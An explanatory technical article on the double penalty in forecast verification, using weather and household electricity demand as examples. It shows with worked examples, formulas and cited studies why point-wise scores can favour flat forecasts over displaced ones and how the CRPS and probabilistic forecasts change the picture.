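# The double penalty in scoring point and probabilistic forecasts of volatile quantities

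## What is the double penalty, and where does it arise?

The double penalty is an effect in forecast verification, the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened. A forecast that has an event of the right size and shape in the wrong place or at the wrong time is penalized twice, once for predicting an event that didn't happen there or then, and once for missing the event that did happen. Suppose one weather model predicts a thunderstorm over a town, and a storm of the same size and strength breaks 30 km to the east. Another model predicts no storm anywhere. Most people would prefer the first forecast, which at least warned the region of heavy rain. But if we add up the differences between forecast and observed rain at each point, the first forecast is wrong both over the town and to the east, while the second is wrong only to the east and so scores better.

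Forecasters call the error over the town a false alarm and the error to the east a miss. The double penalty occurs when a score penalises one displaced event as both. Haiden and Lledó (2023) explain it this way for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*. They compare the displaced forecast with a flat one, which has the same value everywhere and so contains no event. They point out that anyone who had to issue warnings would also look at the forecast for neighbouring points, and would get more from the displaced forecast than from the flat one. Timing errors have the same effect. In *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, Lledó, Haiden and colleagues give the example of rain from a convective cell (a single storm cloud that grows from rising warm air), which a model may put in the wrong place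 or at the wrong hour.

The penalty depends on how large the displacement is relative to the event. According to Goeber and Wilson in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, a forecast incurs the full penalty when it misplaces a feature by roughly the feature's width or more, and a smaller one when forecast and event partly overlap. A 30 km shift therefore hardly matters for a rain area 500 km across but brings the full penalty for a narrow squall line. For single storms on a fine grid, an even smaller shift is enough. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, a 2026 paper on radar-based prediction, gives the example of a storm forecast 10 km from its observed position, which pixel-by-pixel comparison counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

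### Point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts

A point forecast gives one number for each time or place, such as 12 mm of rain in a grid square. The usual measures of its quality are the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the differences between forecast and observation, and the mean squared error, which averages their squares and so gives large differences more weight. The root mean square error is the square root of the mean squared error and has the same units as the data. All of these are point-wise, meaning they compare each forecast value only with the observation for the same time or place. They do not account for distance, so once the forecast storm and the real one no longer overlap, a displacement of 30 km gives the same error as one of 3,000 km.

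A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Suppose a house draws 4 kW in exactly one of four half-hour slots each evening and nothing in the other three, and each slot is equally likely to have the peak. The marginal distributions describe each slot on its own, with a 25 per cent chance of 4 kW and a 75 per cent chance of zero. The joint distribution covers the whole evening, with four possible paths that each have one peak and a probability of one quarter.

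The marginals do not determine the joint distribution. If the forecaster treated the slots as independent, with a 25 per cent chance of a peak in each, about a third of the resulting evenings would have no peak and about a quarter would have two or more, whereas this house has exactly one peak each evening. Weather services usually express joint distributions as an ensemble, a set of complete alternative forecasts called members. Four members would be enough for the household, one for each possible position of the peak.

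A probabilistic forecast should be calibrated and sharp. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so a peak given a 25 per cent chance occurs on about a quarter of such evenings. Sharpness means that the distribution is narrow. If the occupant always works late on Thursdays, a forecaster may put 90 per cent on the fourth slot for that day. This is sharper than an even spread over the four slots, and it is also calibrated if the peak falls in that slot on nine Thursdays in ten. Naming the same slot with certainty every evening would be as sharp as possible but badly calibrated, because the peak would fall there only one evening in four.

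### Scoring rules and the CRPS

A scoring rule turns a probabilistic forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Authors differ on whether high or low should be good; here lower is better unless stated otherwise. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the average score of a forecaster who states the distribution $P$ when outcomes really follow $Q$. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

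and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P=Q$. Under a strictly proper rule, then, forecasters do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe, and any shading of the probabilities costs them. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and to John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the Lisp programming language, who first stated the modern concept clearly in 1956.

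A proper scoring rule guarantees that the true distribution ranks first in the long run, but it doesn't determine the order of the other forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. This matters for displaced forecasts, such as one that puts a storm in the wrong place, because they are imperfect by definition.

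The most popular rule in meteorology for a single real-valued quantity is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $x$, and let $y$ be the observed value. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

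The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ equals 1 when $y\le x$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term of the second form is the average distance between a draw and the observation. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which offsets part of the penalty for spread that reflects real uncertainty.

Take one slot of the household evening, with a forecast of 25 per cent for 4 kW and 75 per cent for zero. Between 0 and 4 kW the function $F$ stands at 0.75. If the slot turns out empty, the indicator is 1 over that whole stretch, so the score is $(0.75-1)^2\times4=0.25$. If the peak comes, the indicator is 0 there and the score is $0.75^2\times4=2.25$. The empty case happens three times in four, so the average is 0.75. Other forecasts for the same slot do worse:

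| Stated chance of 4 kW in the slot | CRPS if demand is 0 | CRPS if demand is 4 kW | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent (a certain zero) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 25 per cent (the truth) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 per cent (a certain peak) | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The first and last rows are effectively point forecasts, so their spread term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) points out this equivalence and notes that the score also works for discrete distributions like this one. Point and probabilistic forecasts can therefore be scored on the same scale, in the units of the data. Because the CRPS scores a single quantity, applying it slot by slot involves only the marginal distributions.

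### Volatile series

The double penalty requires peaks so short that a small timing error leaves no overlap between the forecast and actual peaks, and timing so uncertain that such errors are common. Series with both properties are volatile, with large, brief and irregular peaks. Household electricity demand is a standard example. In *Why developing household level energy forecasts is difficult*, Haben describes a person who lives alone, gets up at seven, comes home at five, plugs in the car and cooks. On one unpredictable weekday each week, this person oversleeps and the whole day runs an hour late. The usual profile is an excellent forecast for the other four weekdays. On the late day, it predicts the peaks an hour early, so it is wrong both when it predicts them and when they occur.

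National demand behaves differently because it is a sum over millions of customers, whose differences in timing largely cancel out. In *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting*, Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021) show the effect of aggregation by adding together the demand of between one and 500 households from an Irish smart-meter trial. The weekly profile is relatively smooth above about 100 households and becomes increasingly spiky below that. A local low-voltage feeder, the cable that supplies a few streets, serves about 50 households on average, which puts it in the spiky range. Haben and colleagues thought it likely that the double penalty also affects such feeders, though they knew of no study that had checked.

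Households also differ in how predictable they are. Haben and four colleagues examined three British homes in 2014. One used most of its electricity in one or two peaks at regular daily intervals, another had small irregular peaks on a steady background, and the third had large peaks with no regular pattern. A single household can therefore be quite predictable, so small size alone does not produce the problem.

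In weather, the typical case is convective rain, the kind thunderstorms bring. The storms are small and short-lived, and forecast errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones. In *Assessing Hourly Precipitation Forecast Skill with the Fractions Skill Score*, Zhao and Zhang (2018) checked hourly rain forecasts for China in July and August 2016 on a 10 km grid. They used the threat score, which divides the number of correctly forecast events by the number of events forecast, observed or both, so a perfect score is 1. Eight hours ahead, the score was 0.18 for rain of at least 0.1 mm in the hour, which mostly falls over wide areas, and 0.05 for at least 5 mm, which falls in small patches. Heavy rain is also rarer, which itself lowers the threat score, so displacement need not explain the whole drop. Still, the daily scores at 5 mm were so close to zero that they were hardly any use for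 distinguishing good forecast days from bad ones.

### History of the term

Meteorologists were separating errors of position from other errors by the mid-1990s. Hoffman and colleagues (1995), in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*, split forecast error into three parts. Moving the forecast to fit the analysis (the best reconstruction of the actual weather) removes the displacement error. Making the moved forecast stronger or weaker removes the amplitude error, and whatever remains is residual error. Du and colleagues (2000) applied this split to an ensemble of rainfall forecasts and found that displacement and amplitude accounted for most of the total error. The errors in that case occurred on the scale of whole weather systems, so misplacement is not confined to single storms.

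The problem became pressing when faster computers allowed finer grids. In *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?*, Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2001) concluded from earlier subjective studies that grid spacings of 10 km or less generally give more realistic weather structures, especially over mountains. In the full 2002 paper, they described a case in which a 4 km grid gave more realistic structures and strengths than a coarser one, but traditional scores did not show the improvement because the forecast had a small timing error. Weygandt (2004) similarly found that detailed rain forecasts often scored worse than smoother ones because they produced "near-misses" for the heaviest falls, even where they captured the general character of the rain well.

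Later authors credit the idea to different sources. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) credits Hoffman's 1995 paper and Elizabeth Ebert's 2008 review of "fuzzy" verification methods, which compare forecast and observation over neighbourhoods instead of single points. The household literature cites a 2009 paper by Keil and Craig. The phrase is older than the 2008 and 2009 papers. In January 2003, Bougeault wrote in *The WGNE survey of verification methods for numerical prediction of weather elements* that the effect was "generally known as" the double penalty problem, so the term was evidently already common among weather modellers. He pointed readers to Mass's 2002 paper and to Anthes's review *Regional models of the atmosphere in middle latitudes* (1983). His survey, which covered many national weather centres, also recorded wide agreement that scores should tolerate reasonably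 small errors of place and time.

The term reached electricity forecasting through Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy consumption*. They wanted forecasts for scheduling a battery to reduce peaks on the local network. For 600 British households, they forecast one week's half-hourly demand by three methods: a flat line at the previous week's average, a copy of the same day in the previous week, and an average over earlier weeks that first aligned their peaks. They scored all three with a point-wise error that raises each difference to the fourth power, to give missed peaks more weight. The flat line did at least as well as the copy of the previous week in 495 of the 600 homes, and at least as well as the peak-aligned average in 240, although it is useless for scheduling a battery.

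When Haben and colleagues allowed forecast values to move by up to an hour and a half before comparison, the averaged forecast overtook the flat line in 208 of those 240 homes. These are probably the 35 per cent of households Haben mentions in the later article. The reversal needs careful interpretation, because moving values can help a forecast with peaks but not a flat one.

The pattern persists in current weather models. *Performance Evaluation of the WeatherEx Forecasting System (WFS) for Extreme Monsoon Rainfall* (2026) compares a 4 km and a 6 km rainfall product with measurements at 108 stations in Kerala, India. The finer product caught about 24 per cent of the falls above 200 mm, substantially more than the coarser one, but its mean absolute and root mean square errors were much larger. The paper attributes the larger errors to displaced local features. Forecasting too much heavy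 rain would have raised them too, and the finer product's false alarms also rose at the highest thresholds.

Recent writing sometimes also uses the term for a consequence of the double penalty. In *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026), it means that blurring a forecast can improve its mean squared error while making it less realistic. This is the sense that matters to builders of machine-learned weather models, who often train them on mean squared error. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) extends the question to ensembles. It provides artificial probabilistic forecasts shifted by known distances, and one that predicts no event, so that users can find the shift at which the empty forecast starts to do better on a given score.

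## Why can a flat forecast beat a displaced one?

The house has one 4 kW peak in four half-hour slots. One evening the peak comes in the third slot, but the forecast put it in the second. The forecast is 4 kW too high in the second slot and 4 kW too low in the third, so its absolute errors add up to 8 and its squared errors to 32. A flat forecast of zero is wrong only in the third slot, so its totals are half as large, at 4 and 16.

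Another flat forecast, of 1 kW throughout, does better still on squared error. Each slot has a one in four chance of the 4 kW peak, so expected demand is 1 kW in every slot. The forecast is 1 kW too high in three slots and 3 kW too low in the slot with the peak, for a total absolute error of 6 and a total squared error of 12.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kW in the right slot | 0 | 0 |
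| 4 kW in a wrong slot | 8 | 32 |
| 4 kW in one chosen slot, average over many evenings | 6 | 24 |
| Zero throughout | 4 | 16 |
| 1 kW throughout | 6 | 12 |

The third row assumes that the forecaster has no idea which slot to choose and so is right one evening in four. If the forecaster instead picks the right slot with probability $q$, the average squared error is $32(1-q)$, which is below the flat forecast's 12 only when $q$ exceeds 62.5 per cent. Someone who was right on six evenings in ten would still do worse than a flat 1 kW forecast. To beat the zero forecast on either measure, the forecaster must be right more than 50 per cent of the time.

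### The mean and the median

These results follow from what each error measure rewards. Let $f$ be the forecast for one slot, somewhere between 0 and 4 kW. The expected squared error is

$$\tfrac14(4-f)^2+\tfrac34f^2=(f-1)^2+3,$$

which is smallest at $f=1$, the mean. The same holds for any quantity $Y$ with mean $\mu$, because the expected squared error always splits into $\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(f-\mu)^2$. The forecaster can do nothing about the variance, and the second term vanishes only at the mean.

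The expected absolute error in the slot is

$$\tfrac14(4-f)+\tfrac34f=1+\tfrac12f,$$

so every extra kilowatt makes it worse and the best forecast is zero. In general, raising a forecast slightly increases the absolute error whenever the outcome lies below it and reduces the error whenever the outcome lies above. The best value is therefore the one with equal chances on either side, the median. Here three outcomes in four are zero, so the median is zero too. As *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out, the two measures agree on the best forecast only if the distribution is symmetric. Household demand is far from symmetric, since it is low most of the time and occasionally very high.

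Neither of the two best forecasts resembles a real evening in this house, because demand never stays at 1 kW and every evening has a peak. Any other error measure that scores each slot separately and adds up the results also leads to a flat forecast. The four slots have identical marginal distributions, so the same number is best for each.

A planner who fears missed peaks could penalize each kilowatt of under-forecast more than each kilowatt of over-forecast. Up to a ratio of three to one, the best forecast stays at zero. Above that ratio it jumps to 4 kW in all four slots, which amounts to forecasting four peaks. The Huber loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error, because it squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats the mean and the median as limiting cases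 of the forecast that minimizes expected Huber loss. In the household example, the best forecast under a Huber loss that switches over at 1.5 kW is a flat 0.5 kW.

The flat forecast arguably deserves to win if the user wants the mean demand in each slot, which is 1 kW. It would serve a supplier with a thousand such houses very well, because together they draw about 1,000 kW in every slot if their peaks fall independently. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that a forecaster needs to know in advance either the scoring function or the feature of the distribution that the user wants, such as the mean or a quantile. The paper also shows that only one family of scores, the Bregman functions, rewards forecasting the mean. Squared error is the best-known member, and the flat 1 kW would have the best expected score under all the others too.

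A sum of slot-by-slot errors is the wrong score for deciding which forecast gives the better picture of a single evening. What a typical evening looks like, with one peak of the right height, depends on the joint distribution of the four slots, which such a sum does not measure.

### Near misses and far misses

In the household example, a peak forecast one slot early has the same error as one forecast two slots early, because the peak is only one slot wide and any shift removes the overlap completely. For a longer peak, the error grows with the shift until the overlap is gone. Suppose a peak of height $h$ lasts for a time $w$, and the forecast has it too late by $d$. If $d$ is smaller than $w$, the forecast misses the first stretch of length $d$ and adds a false stretch of length $d$ at the end, so the total absolute error is $2dh$. A forecast of zero has an error of $wh$, so the displaced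 forecast is better only if the shift is less than half the peak's duration. Squared error has the same break-even point, because $h^2$ replaces $h$ in both errors.

Once $d$ reaches $w$, the overlap is gone and the error stays at $2wh$ however much further the forecast drifts.

Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project* with artificial rain areas on a map. They drew an observed ellipse of rain and several forecasts, each with a known error. One forecast ellipse had the right shape and touched the observed one, with its centre about 200 km away. Another had the right shape but lay about 800 km away. A third was four times too wide and a quarter of the right height. All three had a root mean square error of 3.514 mm, a correlation with the observations of −0.024 and a threat score of zero. A forecast of no rain would have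 had a root mean square error of about 2.48 mm (3.514 divided by $\sqrt2$), because a displaced copy that doesn't overlap the observed rain has twice the squared error of an empty map.

The most exaggerated forecast had the best threat score of the five, 0.107, because its rain area, though eight times too large, covered part of the observed ellipse. It also had the worst root mean square error, 6.875 mm. Ahijevych and colleagues note that a hydrologist might prefer this forecast, and they recommend showing the bias next to the threat score because overforecasting can raise the threat score.

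Haben and colleagues built a similar test for electricity in their 2014 paper. They compared four forecasts of a single peak in a series of 20 time points, using the fourth-power error that they also used for real homes. A well-timed peak had an error of 0.20, a peak displaced by a few steps had 0.99, a peak displaced much further had 1.00, and a flat line at the average had 0.82. They considered the peak displaced by a few steps reasonable for planning when to discharge a battery, but considered the flat line and the peak displaced much further poor.

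### Raising the exponent

Their fourth-power error is the case $p=4$ of a family called the p-norms:

$$E_p=\Bigl(\sum_i|f_i-x_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast and $x_i$ the observation at time $i$. With $p=1$ this is the total absolute error, and with $p=2$ it is the square root of the total squared error. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the biggest errors.

In the household example, the forecast of zero has one error of 4 kW, so its p-norm is 4 for every $p$. The displaced peak has two such errors, so its p-norm is $4\times2^{1/p}$. The factor $2^{1/p}$ shrinks as $p$ grows but stays above 1 for every finite $p$. In the limit as $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest error counts and the two forecasts tie.

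| $p$ | Displaced peak | Ratio to the zero forecast | Best flat line | Error of the best flat line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 kW | 4 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 1 kW | 3.46 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 1.19 | 1.64 kW | 2.69 |
| Infinity | 4 | 1 | 2 kW | 2 |

Raising the exponent is a poor remedy because it makes the zero forecast less attractive only by making a different flat line more attractive, as the last two columns show. As $p$ rises, the best flat line moves up towards half the height of the peak, and its error falls faster than that of the zero forecast. The displaced peak's error is 2 times that of the best flat line at $p=1$, 1.63 times at $p=2$, 1.77 times at $p=4$ and 2 times again in the limit.

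### The general result

For squared error, the size of the effect depends on just two properties of a forecast: how much it varies and how well it correlates with what happens. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short derivation. Measure everything as a departure from the long-run average, and choose units in which the observed quantity $Y$ has a variance of 1. Let the forecast $X$ have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with $Y$. The expected squared error is then the sum of the two variances, $\sigma^2$ and 1, less twice the covariance, which is $\sigma\rho$:

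$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho=(\sigma-\rho)^2+1-\rho^2.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $\sigma$, and it vanishes when $\sigma=\rho$. A forecaster whose correlation is 0.6 therefore gets the lowest squared error by shrinking the forecast's variation to 60 per cent of reality's. Matching the real variation, $\sigma=1$, is best only if the correlation is perfect. Subich and colleagues assume normal distributions, but the algebra uses only means and variances, so it holds for spiky data too. It also holds separately at each spatial scale of a weather map, which matters for models trained on squared error.

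Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score*, gets the same answer from the sample statistics of a finite set of forecasts. Antonio also shows that an error in the average level adds its square to the total, regardless of the variation, and that if the correlation is negative, the best forecast has no variation, since a standard deviation cannot go below zero.

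A flat forecast at the average has $\sigma=0$ and an error of 1. A realistic forecast has $\sigma=1$ and an error of $2-2\rho$, so the flat forecast has the smaller error whenever $\rho$ is below one half.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Realistic forecast ($\sigma=1$) | Damped forecast ($\sigma=\rho$) | Flat forecast ($\sigma=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
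| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 1 |

The same rule applies to the household example. A forecaster who picks the right slot with probability $q$ has a correlation of $(4q-1)/3$ with actual demand, taken over all slots and evenings. This equals one half at $q=62.5$ per cent, the break-even point found earlier. In a long series with rare peaks, the correlation is roughly the fraction of the actual peak that the forecast peak overlaps, so it falls to one half when the forecast is shifted by about half the peak's duration.

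A realistic forecast scores worse than the mean even when the forecaster knows the true distribution exactly. Suppose the forecaster issues one complete evening drawn at random from that distribution. The forecast and the outcome are then independent draws with the same mean and variance, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the variance. Forecasting the mean instead gives an expected squared error equal to the variance. This two-to-one ratio holds however predictable the series is, and it matches the 24 and 12 in the first table.

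The same factor of √2 appears in long-range weather forecasting. The ECMWF user guide (ECMWF, 2015) explains that a good model's root mean square error levels off at √2 times, or 41 per cent above, the error of a climatological average, which is the usual weather for the place and season. By then the model still produces realistic highs and lows, but their positions are unrelated to the real ones. The guide also gives the break-even correlation of 50 per cent, and remarks that a model with too little variability gets a lower root mean square error. It calls this bad in a weather model but good in a processed forecast for end users.

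The threshold of one half is less of a problem for large weather systems than for storms or kettles. By ECMWF's rule of thumb, a forecast of the largest weather patterns stops being useful when its correlation falls to about 60 per cent, so forecasters have already stopped relying on the detailed map by the time the climatological average scores better. For a half-hour peak, though, a timing error of a quarter of an hour is enough to lower the correlation to one half, even though someone charging a battery might hardly notice the error.

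A forecaster with an ensemble can do better by averaging its members than by shrinking one of them. Averaging cancels the details on which the members disagree and keeps those they share. If the ensemble is perfect and each member has a correlation of 0.5 with reality, a single member has a squared error of 1, its damped version 0.75 and the ensemble mean 0.5. In its current guide, ECMWF reports that for temperature about 1.5 km up, the ensemble mean is as well correlated with the observed pattern at nine and a half days as an individual member is at seven. Damping alone leaves a correlation unchanged, so that gain comes from the cancelling.

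### How often it happens in real homes

In an article on household forecasting, Haben writes that a flat forecast beat a more realistic spiky one for 35 per cent of households. The figure comes from the 2014 study of 600 British homes, which used ten weeks of readings from each home, collected in a trial run by Scottish and Southern Energy. At midnight on each day of the tenth week, the researchers forecast the day's 48 values from the earlier readings. They calculated the 4-norm of the errors for each day and averaged it over the week. The study's table counts the homes in which each spiky forecast beat the flat one, before and after the researchers allowed its values to shift in time.

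| Forecast | Better than the flat line as it stands | Better only after moving values | Not better either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day of the previous week | 105 | 270 | 225 |
| Average of earlier weeks with peaks aligned | 360 | 208 | 32 |

The 208 homes in the second row are 34.7 per cent of 600, so the 35 per cent figure almost certainly covers only the homes where small shifts changed the verdict. How often the flat line does at least as well as a realistic forecast depends on which forecast one calls realistic. On the ordinary score, it was at least as good as the averaged forecast in 40 per cent of homes and at least as good as the copy of the previous week in 82.5 per cent.

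The gap between the two rows is about what we would expect from the general result, although that result strictly concerns squared error. Last week's demand varies as much as this week's, so the copy has no damping. The other forecast starts from the median of earlier weeks in each half-hour, then averages in each week after aligning its peaks, which smooths out some of the irregular demand. It varies less than a real day but more than a flat line, and it loses to the flat line less often than the copy does.

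The peaky forecasts could have fared worse against a higher flat line. The one tested was set at the average, but under the 4-norm the best flat line for spiky data is usually higher, as in the household example. The test covered only one week, so it gives little evidence of how the result varies over the year. The later review of low-voltage forecasting by Haben and colleagues describes the result as one about "the absolute error". In the 2014 paper that label means the 4-norm without shifting, so the counts do not apply to the mean absolute error.

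The 2014 study examined three homes closely. Both peaky forecasts beat the flat line for the home with regular peaks, although it used the least electricity, 5.5 kWh a day. The flat line scored best for the other two, which used 9.9 and 18.1 kWh a day.

*An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) provides a check of the formula. It forecasts the hourly demand of 560 London homes one day ahead. Its simplest method copies the previous day, so the forecasts vary about as much as real demand, and their correlation $\rho$ with real demand was 0.697. The paper reports $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of demand, so a flat forecast at the average scores zero. For a forecast that varies as much as demand, the formula gives an $R^2$ of $2\rho-1$, or 0.394, close to the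 reported 0.391.

The nine neural networks in the same benchmark, all trained on squared error, fit the other case of the formula, where $\sigma=\rho$ and $R^2$ should therefore equal $\rho^2$. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.763 and a reported $R^2$ of 0.582, which is the square of 0.763. Its forecasts must therefore have varied only about three-quarters as much as real demand.

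Copying the previous day's demand comfortably beats the flat line in London, which seems to contradict the 2014 study. This is probably partly because Kavoosighafi and colleagues pooled all the homes. Large users stay large from one day to the next, which raises the correlation even if every peak is mistimed. A separate flat line for each home, as in the 2014 study, is harder to beat. Hourly averaging also smooths out some of the timing errors that show up in half-hourly readings. In the benchmark's second dataset, which covers 73 American homes with 15-minute readings and much more variable demand, the copy had a negative $R^2$, so a flat line at the average would have been more accurate.

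## Does a probabilistic forecast escape the double penalty?

A flat forecast does well on point errors partly because a point forecast cannot express that a peak is certain to come at an unknown time. A probabilistic forecast can give several half-hours some chance of a peak, and a proper score rewards stating those chances honestly. In *A scalable method for probabilistic short-term forecasting of individual households consumption*, Botman, Lago and colleagues therefore present probabilistic forecasting as a way to overcome what they call the "double peak penalty". Haben and colleagues also favour probabilistic forecasts for local networks because demand there is so volatile, although only 44 of the 221 papers they reviewed had any probabilistic element.

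Botman and colleagues offer indirect evidence. For each of 363 Irish customers, they trained a small neural network to forecast the next day's half-hourly demand. They collected its errors at each time of day on a separate stretch of data and added the spread of those errors to later forecasts. The average CRPS was 0.242, against 0.325 for a baseline that copied the previous day and added a spread in the same way. Both forecasts were probabilistic, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the spread helped with mistimed peaks. For future work, they suggest using the 2014 error measure, which lets peaks shift in time, to reduce the double penalty in the network's point forecast. They evidently don't think the added spread removes the penalty completely.

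### The household evening scored with the CRPS

In the household example, an honest forecaster gives each of the four slots a 25 per cent chance of 4 kW. The CRPS, for which lower is better, then totals 3 across the four slots every evening. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the zero forecast scores 4. A forecast that places the peak in one randomly chosen slot scores 8 when wrong and 6 on average. The honest forecast's score is a quarter lower than that of the zero forecast, the best point forecast here.

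We can also see why the forecasts come out in this order. If the forecaster states a chance $s_i$ of 4 kW in slot $i$, the average total is

$$3+4\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(s_i-\tfrac14\right)^2.$$

The 3 comes from uncertainty that no forecaster can reduce without knowing more about the occupant. The rest of each score depends on how far the stated chances are from the true ones. The zero forecast is 25 percentage points too low in every slot, which adds 1. The certain peak is 75 points too high in one slot and 25 points too low in the other three, which adds 3. Measured by the chances in each slot, the zero forecast is therefore closer to the truth than the certain peak, even though every real evening has a peak.

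Some forecasts fall between the honest forecast and the certain peak, favouring one slot without ruling out the others. The forecaster in the table below favours the second slot for no good reason and splits the remaining probability equally among the other three.

| Stated chance for the second slot | Cost if the peak comes there | Cost if it comes elsewhere | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent (honest) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
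| 50 per cent | 1.33 | 4 | 3.33 |
| 70 per cent | 0.48 | 5.28 | 4.08 |
| 90 per cent | 0.05 | 6.99 | 5.25 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 8 | 6 |

A forecaster who has no idea of the timing can overstate the chance of one slot up to about 68 per cent and still score better than the zero forecast.

Suppose the forecaster knows something about the timing, so that the favoured slot is right with probability $q$, and reports that probability. The average penalty is then $\tfrac83(1-q)(1+2q)$, compared with $8(1-q)$ for someone who names the same slot with certainty. At $q=60$ per cent the two penalties are 2.35 and 3.20. In the squared-error comparison, a forecaster who named one slot outright and was right on six evenings in ten scored worse than a flat line. Under the CRPS, a forecaster who reports honest probabilities beats every flat point forecast, whatever the value of $q$.

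The score still penalises the honest forecaster for both a miss and a false alarm, but less for each. The slot with the peak contributes 2.25 of the total of 3, because the forecast gave it only a 25 per cent chance. The three empty slots contribute the other 0.75, because the forecast gave each of them some chance of a peak.

### Spreading the peak over real days

Gilbert, Browell and Stephen (2022), in *Probabilistic load forecasting for the low voltage network*, used readings taken in 2013 from 742 London homes to forecast the distribution of each home's demand in every half-hour of the next day. They also forecast the distribution of the day's peak height and the chance of the peak falling in each of the 48 half-hours. If there was a 10 per cent chance of the peak at six in the evening, their final forecast for that half-hour gave 90 per cent of the weight to the ordinary distribution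 and 10 per cent to the distribution of peak heights.

This mixture improved the average CRPS over all half-hours by 0.4 per cent compared with their best ordinary probabilistic forecast. In the half-hours when the daily peak occurred, it improved the score by 6 per cent, from 0.47 to 0.44. The scores in the other 47 half-hours must therefore have got slightly worse, cancelling roughly half of the gain at the peak. We would expect this from the household example, since extra probability of a peak helps at the right time and counts as a small false alarm at every other time.

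The mixture had little information about timing. Gilbert and colleagues scored the timing forecasts on their own, and across single homes these were less than 0.5 per cent better than the usual seasonal pattern of peak times. Results for individual homes ranged from 10 per cent worse to 10 per cent better. For the largest substation the improvement was over 20 per cent, because the combined demand of hundreds of homes peaks at a much more regular time. Most of the gain for households must therefore have come from forecasting the height of the peak and spreading it sensibly over the day.

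Gilbert and colleagues also report a double penalty in their ordinary probabilistic forecasts. Their most elaborate forecast beat simple benchmarks by 3 to 4 per cent over all half-hours, but in the half-hours of the daily peak it did worse than a distribution of past demand at the same time of day. They attribute this reversal to the double penalty, but it could also come from the way they selected the half-hours. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that judging forecasts only on the cases where an event occurred is incompatible with proper evaluation. If we score the household evening only in the slot with the peak, the honest forecast receives a penalty of 2.25, while a forecast that gives 4 kW with certainty in all four slots receives none.

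A forecast with a wide upper tail will score well on such a test whether or not the width is justified. The mixture's upper tail was too wide on average, while the ordinary forecast's was too narrow. The small improvement over all half-hours is therefore better evidence for the method than the larger improvement at the peaks.

### Ensembles that agree on the wrong place

These gains depend on the forecaster spreading probability over several possible times. If every member of a household ensemble peaks in the second slot, the marginal distributions are the same as for a certain peak there, and the penalty is 8 when the peak comes in the third. A little spread hardly helps. With 90 per cent of the probability on the second slot, the total penalty is still 6.99, of which 3.24 comes from the false alarm and 3.74 from the miss.

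Skok and Pic measured the effect of such confident displacement with the artificial fields in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields*. The observed field is a line of 101 grid points where the value is 50, except for a bell-shaped event that peaks at 70 at point 25 and has a standard deviation of 10 grid points. The forecast at each point is a normal distribution centred on the same curve, with a standard deviation of 10 units. Skok and Pic moved this forecast to the right by 0 to 50 grid points and compared it with a forecast that has no event, only the same spread around a constant 50.

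The uncertainty in the displaced forecast concerns how high the quantity will be. There is none about where the event is.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in the right place | 0.19 | 2.34 | 25.19 |
| Event 25 points away | 109.52 | 5.96 | 82.44 |
| Event 50 points away | 135.01 | 6.78 | 91.86 |
| No event | 65.07 | 4.48 | 59.78 |
| No event, extra spread in the right place | 65.07 | 4.27 | 57.81 |
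| No event, extra spread 25 points away | 65.07 | 4.92 | 62.80 |
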